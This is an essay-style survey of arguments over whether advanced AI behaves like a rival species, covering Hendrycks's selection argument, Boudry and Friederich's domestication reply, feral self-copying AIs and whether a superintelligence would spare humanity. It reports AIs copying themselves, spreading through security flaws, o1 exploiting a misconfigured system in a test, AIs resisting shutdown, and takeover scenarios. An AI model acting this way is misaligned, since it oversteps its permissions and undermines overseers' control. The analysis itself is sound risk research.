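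## Whether AI systems resemble a rival species

Rats and AIs also differ in origin. People carried rats to many islands but did not design them, whereas people choose what an AI learns from, train it, test it, decide whether to release it and can often withdraw it later. Critics of the species comparisons emphasize this difference more than any other, and Carlsmith, who takes the risk seriously, gave it more weight than his other doubts about the chimpanzee version. Animals compete for food and territory because, among their ancestors, those that competed badly had fewer offspring. If AIs have no such history, how humans treated other animals may be a poor guide to how AIs would treat humans.

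### Where the drive to dominate comes from

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that human intelligence comes with a desire to beat rivals and amass resources only because natural selection, which is a competition, produced both. He described intelligence as skill at finding ways to reach a goal, which doesn't supply the goal itself. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued in a 2019 article that AIs have no survival instinct because they never had to survive in the wild, and that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. LeCun also often cites orangutans, which he says are almost as smart as humans but live mostly alone and have no wish to rule anyone.

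Pinker's claim that intelligence doesn't supply goals is almost the same as the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky use to argue that a superintelligence could be dangerous. Both sides therefore agree that a very intelligent machine wouldn't automatically want to rule us or care about us. Pinker's argument works best against someone who thinks that anything clever enough will want to be in charge.

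A machine without a drive to dominate might also work for people who have one. According to the Scientific American article on evolution and AI, the immediate threat will probably come from hybrids, such as a company whose operations are run by machines and whose human owner supplies the ambition. That danger would come from other people rather than from anything like a new species.

### Competition as a kind of natural selection

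Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, disputes the other half of the argument, that AIs do not evolve. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) starts from the premises that competition among companies and among states may largely decide which AIs spread, and that such selection tends to favor selfishness. He calls behavior selfish if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which leads the mothers to mate again sooner, and the trait persists without any malice. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a machine equivalent, an AI that helps people build smarter successors that happen to be harder to understand.

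Hendrycks gives a hypothetical example of how competition could favor dishonest AIs. Companies give their AIs tasks with limits such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company changes the limit to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its AI usually behaves like the others, but occasionally it has a profitable option that they lack. The company grows and competitors copy its methods, even though nobody set out to build a dishonest AI. If one careful developer builds an AI that puts people first, that developer loses ground to the others.

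Dan Hendrycks's 2023 *Time* essay, *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, gives recommendation algorithms as an existing example of selection. Social media platforms keep the algorithms that hold people's attention and drop the ones that don't, so the most addictive survive. He expects a similar process to favor AIs that are hard to turn off. An AI that runs part of a power grid, for example, will outlast AIs that people can easily do without.

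Hendrycks also thinks competition has been eroding safety for decades. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could read and explain. Later programs learned for themselves, which made them far more capable but much harder to understand, and developers accepted this because they wanted the best performance. This history shows that competition can lead companies to give up some control over what they build, but not that the products became selfish, since a system can be opaque and still do what its owner wants.

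### Lewontin's three conditions

Hendrycks uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin to decide whether AIs evolve. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, later individuals inherit traits from earlier ones, and some variants reproduce more than others. The conditions do not mention genes or bodies, so they can apply to software.

AIs vary, since companies offer many models and customers adjust them for their own purposes. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* observes that every new model adds to the variation on which selection works. But variation in animals begins with random errors in copying DNA. Computers copy files almost perfectly, and most differences between AIs exist because somebody wanted them.

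AI systems also inherit traits, though in an unusual way. Developers reuse designs, data and code, and often build a new model by modifying an old one. *Instrumental succession* compares the first stage of training to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring receive traits that their parents acquired during life, because the model takes on language habits that people learned. Companies also borrow from their rivals, and they can replace a whole design at once. Some critics think that this mix of influences leaves less for natural selection to act on. That may be true of slow, cumulative adaptation, but bacteria also pass genes to unrelated neighbors, which helps antibiotic resistance spread faster.

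As for reproduction, some AI models run on huge numbers of computers while others disappear within months. In 2026 people still made nearly all the decisions about which models to copy, but *Reply to Boudry* (2026), by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, cites two exceptions. In one experiment, AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and in another they spread to new machines by exploiting security flaws. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that this self-copying did not result from evolution but could make evolution possible.

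All three conditions therefore hold for AI in 2026, at least loosely. Whether selfish systems will spread is a further question, and the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes, helps to show why:

average fitness × change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) + E(fitness × change from parent to offspring)

Fitness here means the number of copies an individual leaves. The covariance, written Cov, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term, an average written E, covers differences between parents and offspring. Unlike wild animals, AI systems have developers who can influence both terms, the first by choosing which systems to copy and the second by changing each new version.

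Suppose that 1 percent of AIs cut corners, that each of these leaves 10 percent more copies per generation than an honest AI, and that people catch and delete some of the corner-cutting AIs each generation. These numbers are invented. Because the offspring are exact copies, only the first term matters.

| Share of corner-cutting AIs that people delete each generation | Share of all AIs that cut corners after 50 generations |
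|---|---|
| 0% | 54% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 0.002% |

Deleting just over 9 percent per generation is enough to stop selfishness from spreading. Lewontin's conditions hold in every row, but selfishness takes over in the first and nearly vanishes in the last. Fifty generations would take decades if each were a major new model, but perhaps an afternoon if each were a small program that an AI could rewrite by itself.

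### Breeding dogs and breeding AIs

The fullest reply to Hendrycks comes from the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies inherit their parents' temperament, and people often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Over many generations this has produced meek and obedient animals, the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts.

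Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AIs undergo selection in Lewontin's broad sense, which includes breeding, but his prediction that AIs will be selfish fits only blind selection, in which nobody chooses which traits spread. Hendrycks mentions the distinction in an appendix and says it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether evolution occurs, but it strongly affects which traits evolution favors.

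Under one definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. AIs fit the definition much better, since GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild. Companies also have good reasons to get rid of a model that deceives its users.

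A domesticated animal or AI can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for how well they kill. Such AIs would be as domesticated as Barnett's golden retriever. If the argument is right, it rules out only selfishness that develops without anyone wanting it.

Hendrycks would answer that competition keeps companies from selecting AI traits as carefully as a breeder would. Boudry and Friederich reply that other risky technologies became safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

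Aviation is an encouraging case, but passengers have an unusually strong reason to demand safety because they are on the plane. The owner of an AI that breaks the law without getting caught may profit while someone else suffers. A company's customers will not punish it for harm they never notice, so the comparison with aviation depends heavily on regulators and courts. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than reactors or aircraft because it has more uses and its makers understand it less well, but they don't think either difference would favor selfishness.

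### When AIs would stop being domesticated

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance would fail if AIs copied themselves without human permission, passed on their differences to their copies, and competed for computing power or money over many generations. They call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. It might begin with an accidental release, or with someone deliberately making AIs fight for survival. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs with such a history would probably resist being switched off.

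An AI that redesigned itself would be a different case because it would plan its changes rather than evolve blindly. Boudry and Friederich are probably right about that, but such an AI could still be as far outside human control as a feral one. They accept that people should take some of these scenarios seriously.

Experiments with software support the worry about blind selection. In a program called Tierra, small pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and nobody chooses the winners. Some evolved into parasites that used other programs' code to reproduce. In *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call arrangements like this "ecosystem" scenarios, as opposed to "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. They think AI research is moving toward ecosystem scenarios.

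Boudry replied in May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* in Quillette, and also posted his own version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He discusses the trio's best example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the better versions become the parents of the next ones. He points out that people still wrote the coding tests that determine which versions are better, so the process is selective breeding.

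The two sides disagree more deeply about selecting for intelligence. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement about the April paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argues that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, whereas selecting AIs for intelligence will make them better at deceiving people and escaping. Biology supports this contrast, since dogs, pigs and sheep have smaller brains for their size than their wild ancestors, and no AI company is trying to achieve the equivalent.

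Boudry replies that chess programs have improved for decades and can now easily beat any grandmaster, yet they haven't become harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, none of which would help it stay switched on, while an AI that writes code and sends email has many more options.

Writers also disagree about who breeds AI systems. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, anyone can copy and alter it. Müller and his colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that thousands of independent people bred dogs and crops, and that their varied tastes made it less likely that a single type would take over. That is a good point about which traits spread, but it doesn't give anyone a way to withdraw a bad model. Unlike a dog breed, which dies out if people stop breeding it, a downloaded model can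 stay on private computers indefinitely.

They agree about the mechanism that would operate after an escape. Antibiotics leave behind the bacteria that resist them, and imperfect attempts to delete AIs would likewise favor the ones that evade deletion. A corner-cutting AI that inspectors never caught would spread as in the first row of the table above, however many of the others they deleted. Boudry even thinks that someone will probably release self-copying AIs eventually. He supports a ban on doing so, but he expects such a release to lead to something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has never produced a true catastrophe.

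Boudry adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The fungus that destroyed up to 90 species of amphibians is a serious exception. In a footnote, Boudry concedes another, the large mammals that humans drove to extinction in the Ice Age. He says those animals were no match for human intelligence, whereas feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated ones. It is reasonable to hope that this competition would protect us if the domesticated AIs are at least as capable as the feral ones and remain on our side. One of his readers pointed out that feral dogs still behave much more like pets than like wolves. Feral AIs might similarly keep some of the docility that people had bred into them, at least for a while.

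In their July reply, Müller and colleagues object that people can judge a complex AI only by its behavior, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry notes that breeders managed well enough for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But a breeder who misjudged a dog had only one dangerous dog and could learn from the mistake. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have measurable signs that an AI system has become able to evolve, because the line between breeding and an ecosystem is otherwise hard to enforce.

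### Danger without an evolved drive

The indifference claim can still be true even if AIs stay domesticated forever, because it doesn't depend on AIs inheriting a hunger for power. Instrumental convergence, which Hawking cited when a biologist made a similar objection, gives an AI a different reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Russell's example is a robot whose only job is to bring someone coffee. It has no fear of death, but it has a reason to keep running because "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Boudry and Friederich say that this argument is outside the scope of their paper.

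Pinker and LeCun's point about evolution therefore removes one reason to expect an AI to harm us, but not the other. It weakens the gorilla comparison more than the argument about resources, which doesn't depend on an evolved drive.

Boudry has since addressed instrumental convergence separately and considers it weak and speculative. In *What Does AI Want?*, his answer to the July reply, he argues that the word "goal" misleads people. In his view, an animal's goals are lasting drives that it cannot set aside and that belong to a single self with an interest in staying alive, while a program's goals are narrow targets that apply only while it works on a task. He quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who expects that even a superintelligence would just sit there waiting for input. He also cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who notes that one AI product may combine dozens of specialized models,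 each of which runs briefly and then stops.

This is a better objection than the one about evolution, because instrumental convergence depends on certain kinds of goals. A robot whose goals extend only ten seconds ahead has little use for money or allies. But the objection fits chatbots better than the agents that companies were selling by 2026, which could work through long tasks with little supervision. One of Boudry's readers made this point and expected agents with lasting goals to arrive soon. Such agents would have a reason to stay switched on even without an animal's sense of self, because a system with a year-long plan has to keep running to complete it.

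The origin of a motive still affects what people can do about it. A zebra flees from lions whatever else it wants, while the coffee robot avoids the off switch only because it can't bring coffee when it is off. If its developers had given it the goal of bringing coffee only as long as people wanted it running, it would have no reason to resist. Design therefore has an advantage over evolution, provided that developers can reliably give an AI the goal they intend. The laboratories' 2026 incident reports, including OpenAI's on models that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, suggest that current systems do what their developers want most of the time but not reliably.

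### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a rival species. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they object that utopian and dystopian forecasts both treat AI as something like "a separate species". They regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

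In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating AI as a separate species, mainly on the grounds that change will be slow. They expect the largest effects to take decades because inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them are separate stages, each with its own limits. In the future they describe, AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, and a growing share of human work consists of controlling it. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could backfire if AI turns out to be a normal technology, since its main harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality.

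Electricity changed factories slowly because owners had to rebuild them around electric motors and workers had to learn new methods. Companies that adopt AI face similar delays, although AI may be able to plan some of the changes itself.

The view also applies more to a sudden takeover than to slow displacement. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, institutions stop needing people through a long series of ordinary decisions to replace workers with cheaper tools, which requires neither superintelligence nor a new species. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people remain in charge of the tools. Hendrycks would say that those who insist on staying in charge gradually lose out to competitors.

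Some of the disagreement is about words. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that fear of rogue machine minds and hype about AI both depend on broken metaphors, which distort how people understand the technology and misdirect their concern. On the other side, the blog post *AI is not normal technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people, including the post's own author, would like it to be true. That could explain the essay's popularity, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

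In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a restatement from November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more emphasis on how powerful AI may become. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. They chart views on two axes, how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take these delays, and place themselves high on both. They place many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's harshest critics high on the first axis only, because both groups expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They also want society to prepare for harm that gets past other defenses, and they count AI alignment as only one defense among many.

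Kapoor and colleagues now take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to measure how close it is. They see rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check, but a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. If later agents pass that test, human and organizational delays would slow AI development less, though they could still slow AI's spread into hospitals, courts and mines.

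## Whether an indifferent AI would leave humans alone, trade with them or preserve them

Kapoor and his colleagues expect change to be slow enough for people to stay in charge of AI. Other optimists grant that AIs may one day be far more powerful than we are and have different goals, but argue that we would survive even if we weren't in charge, because the AIs would ignore us, trade with us or preserve us. They often cite the same animals as the pessimists, pointing out, for example, that there are still quadrillions of ants even though humans could crush any of them.

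### Toys and plankton

The computer scientist Edward Fredkin said that intelligent machines would not compete with us for our "toys" and doubted that they would have much to say to us. In Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979), he imagines two AIs, Sam and George, who stand close together so that they can exchange thoughts quickly. If you ask Sam what they are talking about, he can only answer "Things in general", because before you finish the question he has probably said more to George than all the people who ever lived have said.

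Fredkin's remark about toys is plausible for jewelry and sports cars. It is less plausible for electricity and land, which machines need too.

In a longer version of the argument, which draws on ecology and game theory, powerful creatures with conflicting aims usually settle into mutualism, conflict avoidance or indifference. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young. The wolves probably keep other predators away, and they leave the young alone because they find more rodents near the monkeys. People and jellyfish avoid each other, since swimming somewhere else is much easier than exterminating jellyfish. Rival criminal gangs also tend to stop short of destroying each other, because a desperate enemy gets harder and harder to finish off. And people ignore most plankton. An AI that only wanted to master the board game Go might ignore us too, although one that wanted to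 turn the Earth into a perfect sphere would be a disaster.

According to this argument, greater ability does not make catastrophe more likely. A technology that could kill every jellyfish in the sea could probably also protect each diver from the few jellyfish nearby. Similarly, it would be easier for a superintelligence to destroy us, but also to avoid us or work with us.

This argument overlooks what the stronger side gives up by staying away, which technology often increases. Oil under a desert was worth very little until people had engines, and then it became worth fighting over. The argument is also reassuring largely because it counts species that people hardly deal with, such as plankton, most of which live in water that nobody wants for anything else. Humans are more like a species that lives on good farmland, because they live on most of the good land there is.

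### When growth reaches people

The main reply to Fredkin is that an AI's use of resources may grow until it reaches ours. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Suppose that a machine economy starts at that level and doubles its use every five years:

| Energy use | Terawatts | Years to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's present use | 20 | 0 |
| 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs | 1,200 | 30 |
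| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 174,000 | 65 |
| Everything the Sun gives out | 380 trillion | 220 |

Heat could become a problem starting at the second row, because machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. If nuclear reactors on Earth supplied the 1,200 terawatts, the heat would warm the planet about as much as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air so far.

The machines could avoid this by moving into space, but they might still not leave us alone. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun is eight light-minutes away and contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. The next nearest star is 4.25 light-years away. The physicist Seth Lloyd showed that a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its energy, most of which is in its mass, so an AI that wanted to do as much computing as possible would have a use for the Sun's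 matter as well as its light.

Nothing guarantees two centuries of doubling, but Yudkowsky explains why he expects AIs to keep growing in his 2024 essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

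Yudkowsky also thinks that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent. His example is a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a computer and retrieve hidden text. A fault in the test kept the target computer from starting. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the target with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without feeling anything about pawns.

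In the example, o1 pursued its goal persistently, but the goal was small. Once o1 had the text, it had no use for more computers. An AI would have a reason to enclose the Sun only if it had a goal that it could always achieve a little more of. Yudkowsky replies that an AI with a hundred different goals needs only one of that kind. He adds that even an AI content with "good enough" might build a successor that isn't, as a lazy person might hire a hard worker. Both are possible, though neither follows from the o1 test.

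His point about numbers is more convincing. If many companies build superintelligences, then even if most of the AIs are easygoing, one ambitious AI could use up what the others left, unless they or their owners stopped it.

### Trading with ants

People who suggest that a superintelligence might trade with us often hear that we don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that this reply underestimates what ants could do for us. She lists nearly twenty useful tasks, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, checking walls for smoke and carrying glue to tiny cracks. Farmers have used ants against pests since about the year 400. We can't take most of this work by force, because killing ants doesn't get it done.

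She estimates the cost of hiring ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms, which would cost about $3 if they accepted something as cheap as sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small Australian marsupial, in about three weeks, or roughly 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll. A colony could therefore clean the floor for about $5 a day, which would buy less than nine minutes of light cleaning by a person at around $35 an hour.

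Grace thinks the main obstacle to such deals is communication. People have no way to explain a job to an ant colony or to offer it payment, and an ant may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes. Even a very crude message would help both sides. If we could tell the ants in a kitchen that there was a plate of honey in the garden, we would not have to poison them.

People and AIs already communicate. Sam, an AI imagined by Fredkin, might find us very slow, but it could offer us a job or ask us to move without explaining all its thoughts.

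Grace doesn't conclude that trade would keep us safe. She expects us to end up less useful to AIs than ants could be to us, because ants can do things we can't, while AIs may eventually do everything people can. But she thinks we may keep some niche uses for a while, perhaps long after AIs become powerful.

Some of her readers thought that communication was not the main obstacle. One pointed out that people communicate well with dogs, and that some animals understand payment, yet people own animals and very rarely trade with them. A famous film dog may earn millions for its trainer and still receive only a biscuit. The same reader mentioned research chimpanzees, which cost more than $20,000 a year to keep and can do no work worth that much, especially since they may attack their employers. Another reader, however, did face a communication problem with a dog that ate deer droppings and ran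 up veterinary bills. The owner would happily have given the dog treats to stop, but had no way to explain the offer.

Being able to communicate isn't enough for trade if the worker costs more than the work is worth, as with the chimpanzee. But some worthwhile trades, like the one over deer droppings, do fail because the parties can't communicate. Another reply was that slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved and used force anyway. An AI that needed our labor might do the same, which would be terrible but would give it a reason to keep us alive.

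### What comparative advantage leaves out

Economics seems to offer a more general reason for an AI to trade with us. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, a result known as comparative advantage. In an example from Yudkowsky's essay, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

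| | Freedonia's hours | Sylvania's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each makes everything for itself | 26 | 50 |
| Sylvania swaps 15 hot dogs for 30 of Freedonia's buns | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia gains an hour by trading with Sylvania, which is worse at both jobs. But the example only compares trading with not trading. Freedonia might gain far more by seizing Sylvania and using the land itself, and Ricardo's result doesn't rule that out. Yudkowsky cites the European colonization of the Americas, where settlers gained from trading with Native Americans but took their land anyway.

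We can roughly estimate how useful a person would have to be for an AI to keep feeding them. The world has about 1,900 square meters of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land could produce around 150,000 kilowatt-hours a year, enough to run about ten of the most advanced AI chips of 2025 continuously. If land were scarce and the AI cared only about output, a person would be worth feeding as long as they did more for it than ten chips. Many people would do so today, particularly those who build and repair the machines. But the threshold rises with each new generation of chips, because they do more with the same electricity while people still need the same amount of food. Land is not yet scarce in this sense, though, and an AI gives up much less by leaving a farm alone while there are empty deserts to build on.

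A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that it shows only that trade is not guaranteed, and gives no real argument that AIs would refuse to trade. Seizing things also has drawbacks, because people would fight back. Large countries mostly buy from their small neighbors instead of invading them, partly for this reason. Another reader answered that Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to invent microscopic weapons that kill everyone before anyone can respond, in which case resistance would do it almost no harm. They then disagree about whether an AI could overpower us so easily, which Ricardo's theory does not address.

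### Why there are still horses

Horses lost most of their economic value when cars and tractors arrived, but they did not die out. The website If Anyone Builds It replies that the number of horses fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910, and that a similar fall in the human population would be the worst event in history.

The figure is about right for the United States. Census takers counted about 24 million horses and mules on American farms in 1910, a few years before the peak, and about 3 million in 1959, a drop of 88 percent. Numbers have partly recovered since, because people keep horses for riding and sport. In 2023 the American horse industry estimated that there were 6 to 7 million. That estimate includes horses that don't live on farms, so it isn't strictly comparable, but it suggests that the fall since 1910 is closer to 70 percent. Worldwide there are about 60 million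 horses, roughly as many as in the early 1960s.

An 88 percent fall in the human population would be a catastrophe but not extinction, because it would leave about a billion people, as many as there were around 1800.

The horse population also fell more slowly than the comparison suggests, by about 4 percent a year for half a century. Horses live for 25 to 30 years, so owners could have caused most of the decline by breeding fewer foals, though they also sent a great many horses to slaughter. Owners made both decisions. For humans to decline in the same way, an AI would need to control whether people had children, or make food and housing too expensive for people to raise them.

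In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says he thinks people keep cows partly because we don't yet know how to turn the same ingredients into something more useful to us. If laboratories learn to grow good meat cheaply, the number of cows might collapse.

The book's website applies this reasoning to the horses that people enjoy. If someone invented an artificial horse that was cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride, there would be even fewer real ones. But some owners love their own horse and would not swap it for a better machine. Only this kind of attachment protects an animal against every substitute. Mountain gorillas have recovered partly because some people feel that way about them. The question is whether an AI would feel anything similar about people, or at least act as if it did.

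### The price of sunlight

It might not have to care very much. The usual reason for thinking so is that the solar system is huge and Earth is a tiny part of it. Yudkowsky's essay calculates how tiny. The Earth blocks a disk of sunlight with an area of πr², where r is the planet's radius. At the Earth's distance d, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The share of sunlight that reaches us is therefore

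πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 million meters)² / (4 × (150 billion meters)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth and lose almost no energy.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, which was about $170 billion. The same share of that is $77. He adds that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need only 800 gigawatts.

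| What the AI would spare | Share of the Sun's output | The same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | About 1 part in 2.2 billion | $77 |
| Enough energy to run 8 billion human bodies | About 1 part in 475 trillion | Less than a twentieth of a cent |

The second row slightly understates the energy an AI would have to give up to sustain humans, because plants capture only a small part of the light that falls on them and growing food the usual way takes much more energy than we get from eating it.

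Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford to; he would also have to want to. His whole fortune would cover only about 2.2 billion payments of $77, and there are far more things than that he could spend $77 on. Sparing the Earth would take little of an AI's energy, which makes it easy for an AI that cares about us but gives an AI that doesn't care no reason to choose the Earth over any other use of that energy. This seems right as a reply to people who rely on the size of the solar system alone.

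Some critics answered that Arnault is a strange example of someone who won't give away small sums. He has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77 in question. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Arnault chooses his own causes, such as the restoration of Notre-Dame, and that any given person is unlikely to be one of them. An earlier version of the essay made the same point with Bill Gates, who gives away far more.

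One reader offered a different comparison, in which you own a small company that earns $77 a year, and Arnault takes it over and builds it into one that earns $170 billion. You ask him to keep paying you $77 a year so that you don't starve, and most people would expect him to agree. This fits our situation better because we would be asking to keep something we already have, and we would have helped create the AI. But we expect Arnault to agree because we imagine he would feel gratitude or shame, so his choice would tell us little about an AI that felt neither.

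Others compared preserving the Earth to setting aside a national park. The Earth makes up only about 0.2 percent of the mass of the Sun's planets, and many countries set aside a larger share of their land for parks. Skeptics replied that parks are mostly on land with little economic value. This is often true, but parks produce little partly because the law restricts development in them.

### Whether an AI might care slightly

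All these comparisons require the person paying to have some concern. Paul Christiano, who had argued with Soares in 2023 that tiny preferences could decide whether an AI kills us, thinks an AI could well have that much concern. He calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that protecting the environment, honoring gods that most of them don't believe in, and supporting many other causes that don't benefit them.

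Christiano has in mind a slight willingness to help whatever weaker creatures happen to exist get what they want, not deep compassion. Humans are the only example we have of a highly intelligent species, and he estimates that we would devote more than a millionth of our resources to such help. He finds it odd to be sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth.

His argument depends on minds being messy. If an AI has many separate preferences, and each has a small chance p of including some concern for existing creatures, the chance that at least one of n preferences does is

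1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI has 1,000 preferences and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being kind to humans, the chance that at least one is kind is 63 percent. Even if that one preference got only a thousandth of the AI's resources, that share could cover the Earth's sunlight two million times over. The numbers are invented, and real preferences would not be independent, but the example shows why Christiano expects a complicated mind to be more likely than a simple one to be slightly kind.

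Soares doubts that an AI's concern for humans would be of the right kind. It might want to satisfy our preferences in a way we would hate. It might grant wishes, and only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. An AI trying to give a baby what it wanted would have to decide whether the baby wanted to grow up. Soares doubts that even humans have the plain helpfulness Christiano describes. He says he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 on helping them develop into creatures that understood friendship, even though the fish might prefer the first option.

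Suppose, in the example above, that only one in a thousand of the possible forms of concern would keep us alive and well. The chance for each preference then falls to one in a million, and the chance that at least one of the 1,000 preferences would save us falls from 63 percent to 0.1 percent. Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Soares is about what fraction of the possible forms of concern would keep us alive and well, and neither has a way to measure it.

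In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Soares and Yudkowsky reprint a parable Soares wrote in 2023 about what the wrong kind of concern could lead to. An AI with complicated drives burns the biosphere for fuel and takes the Sun apart. It then fills galaxies with puppet shows in which roughly human-shaped figures dance and talk, with no conscious audience. The AI preserves something its training taught it to care about, but it does not preserve humans.

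Christiano and Soares also differ over where human kindness came from. Yudkowsky has listed about ten causes, including the need to trade favors, the use of empathy to predict other people, and religion. He concludes that kindness was a lucky accident that AI training is very unlikely to repeat. Christiano argues from the same list that if ten different things can make a mind kinder, other minds probably have some causes of their own. For example, AIs learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and developers reward them for being helpful. He allows that training could remove kindness if it continued long enough in situations where kindness was a serious handicap.

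*Niceness is unnatural* describes one cause of niceness in humans. People are good at spotting cheats and those who only pretend to care, which makes it harder for them to make deals, so real concern that others can verify is useful. Developers could put similar pressure on an AI, but only if they can tell real concern from convincing pretense. The pressure would also stop once the AI no longer needed anyone's trust.

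Christiano's argument may also apply to harmful preferences. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked why an AI with a slight wish to help weaker creatures would not also have a slight wish to watch its enemies suffer or to have power over others, since humans have those preferences too. The reader thought that being killed might be better than depending on the combined effect of such an AI's desires.

Christiano does not expect an AI's slight concern for humans to make a takeover safe. He puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, though he thinks complete indifference would be one of the less likely reasons. A weak AI might kill people because it could not be sure of controlling them, or to make its threats believable. An AI might also dislike humans, or want the Earth in particular for a giant data center.

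He thinks the most likely reason is a war between AIs. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable in peacetime would delay an AI's expansion by about a month, which hardly matters over billions of years. But a few days' delay during a war could decide which AI ended up with everything.
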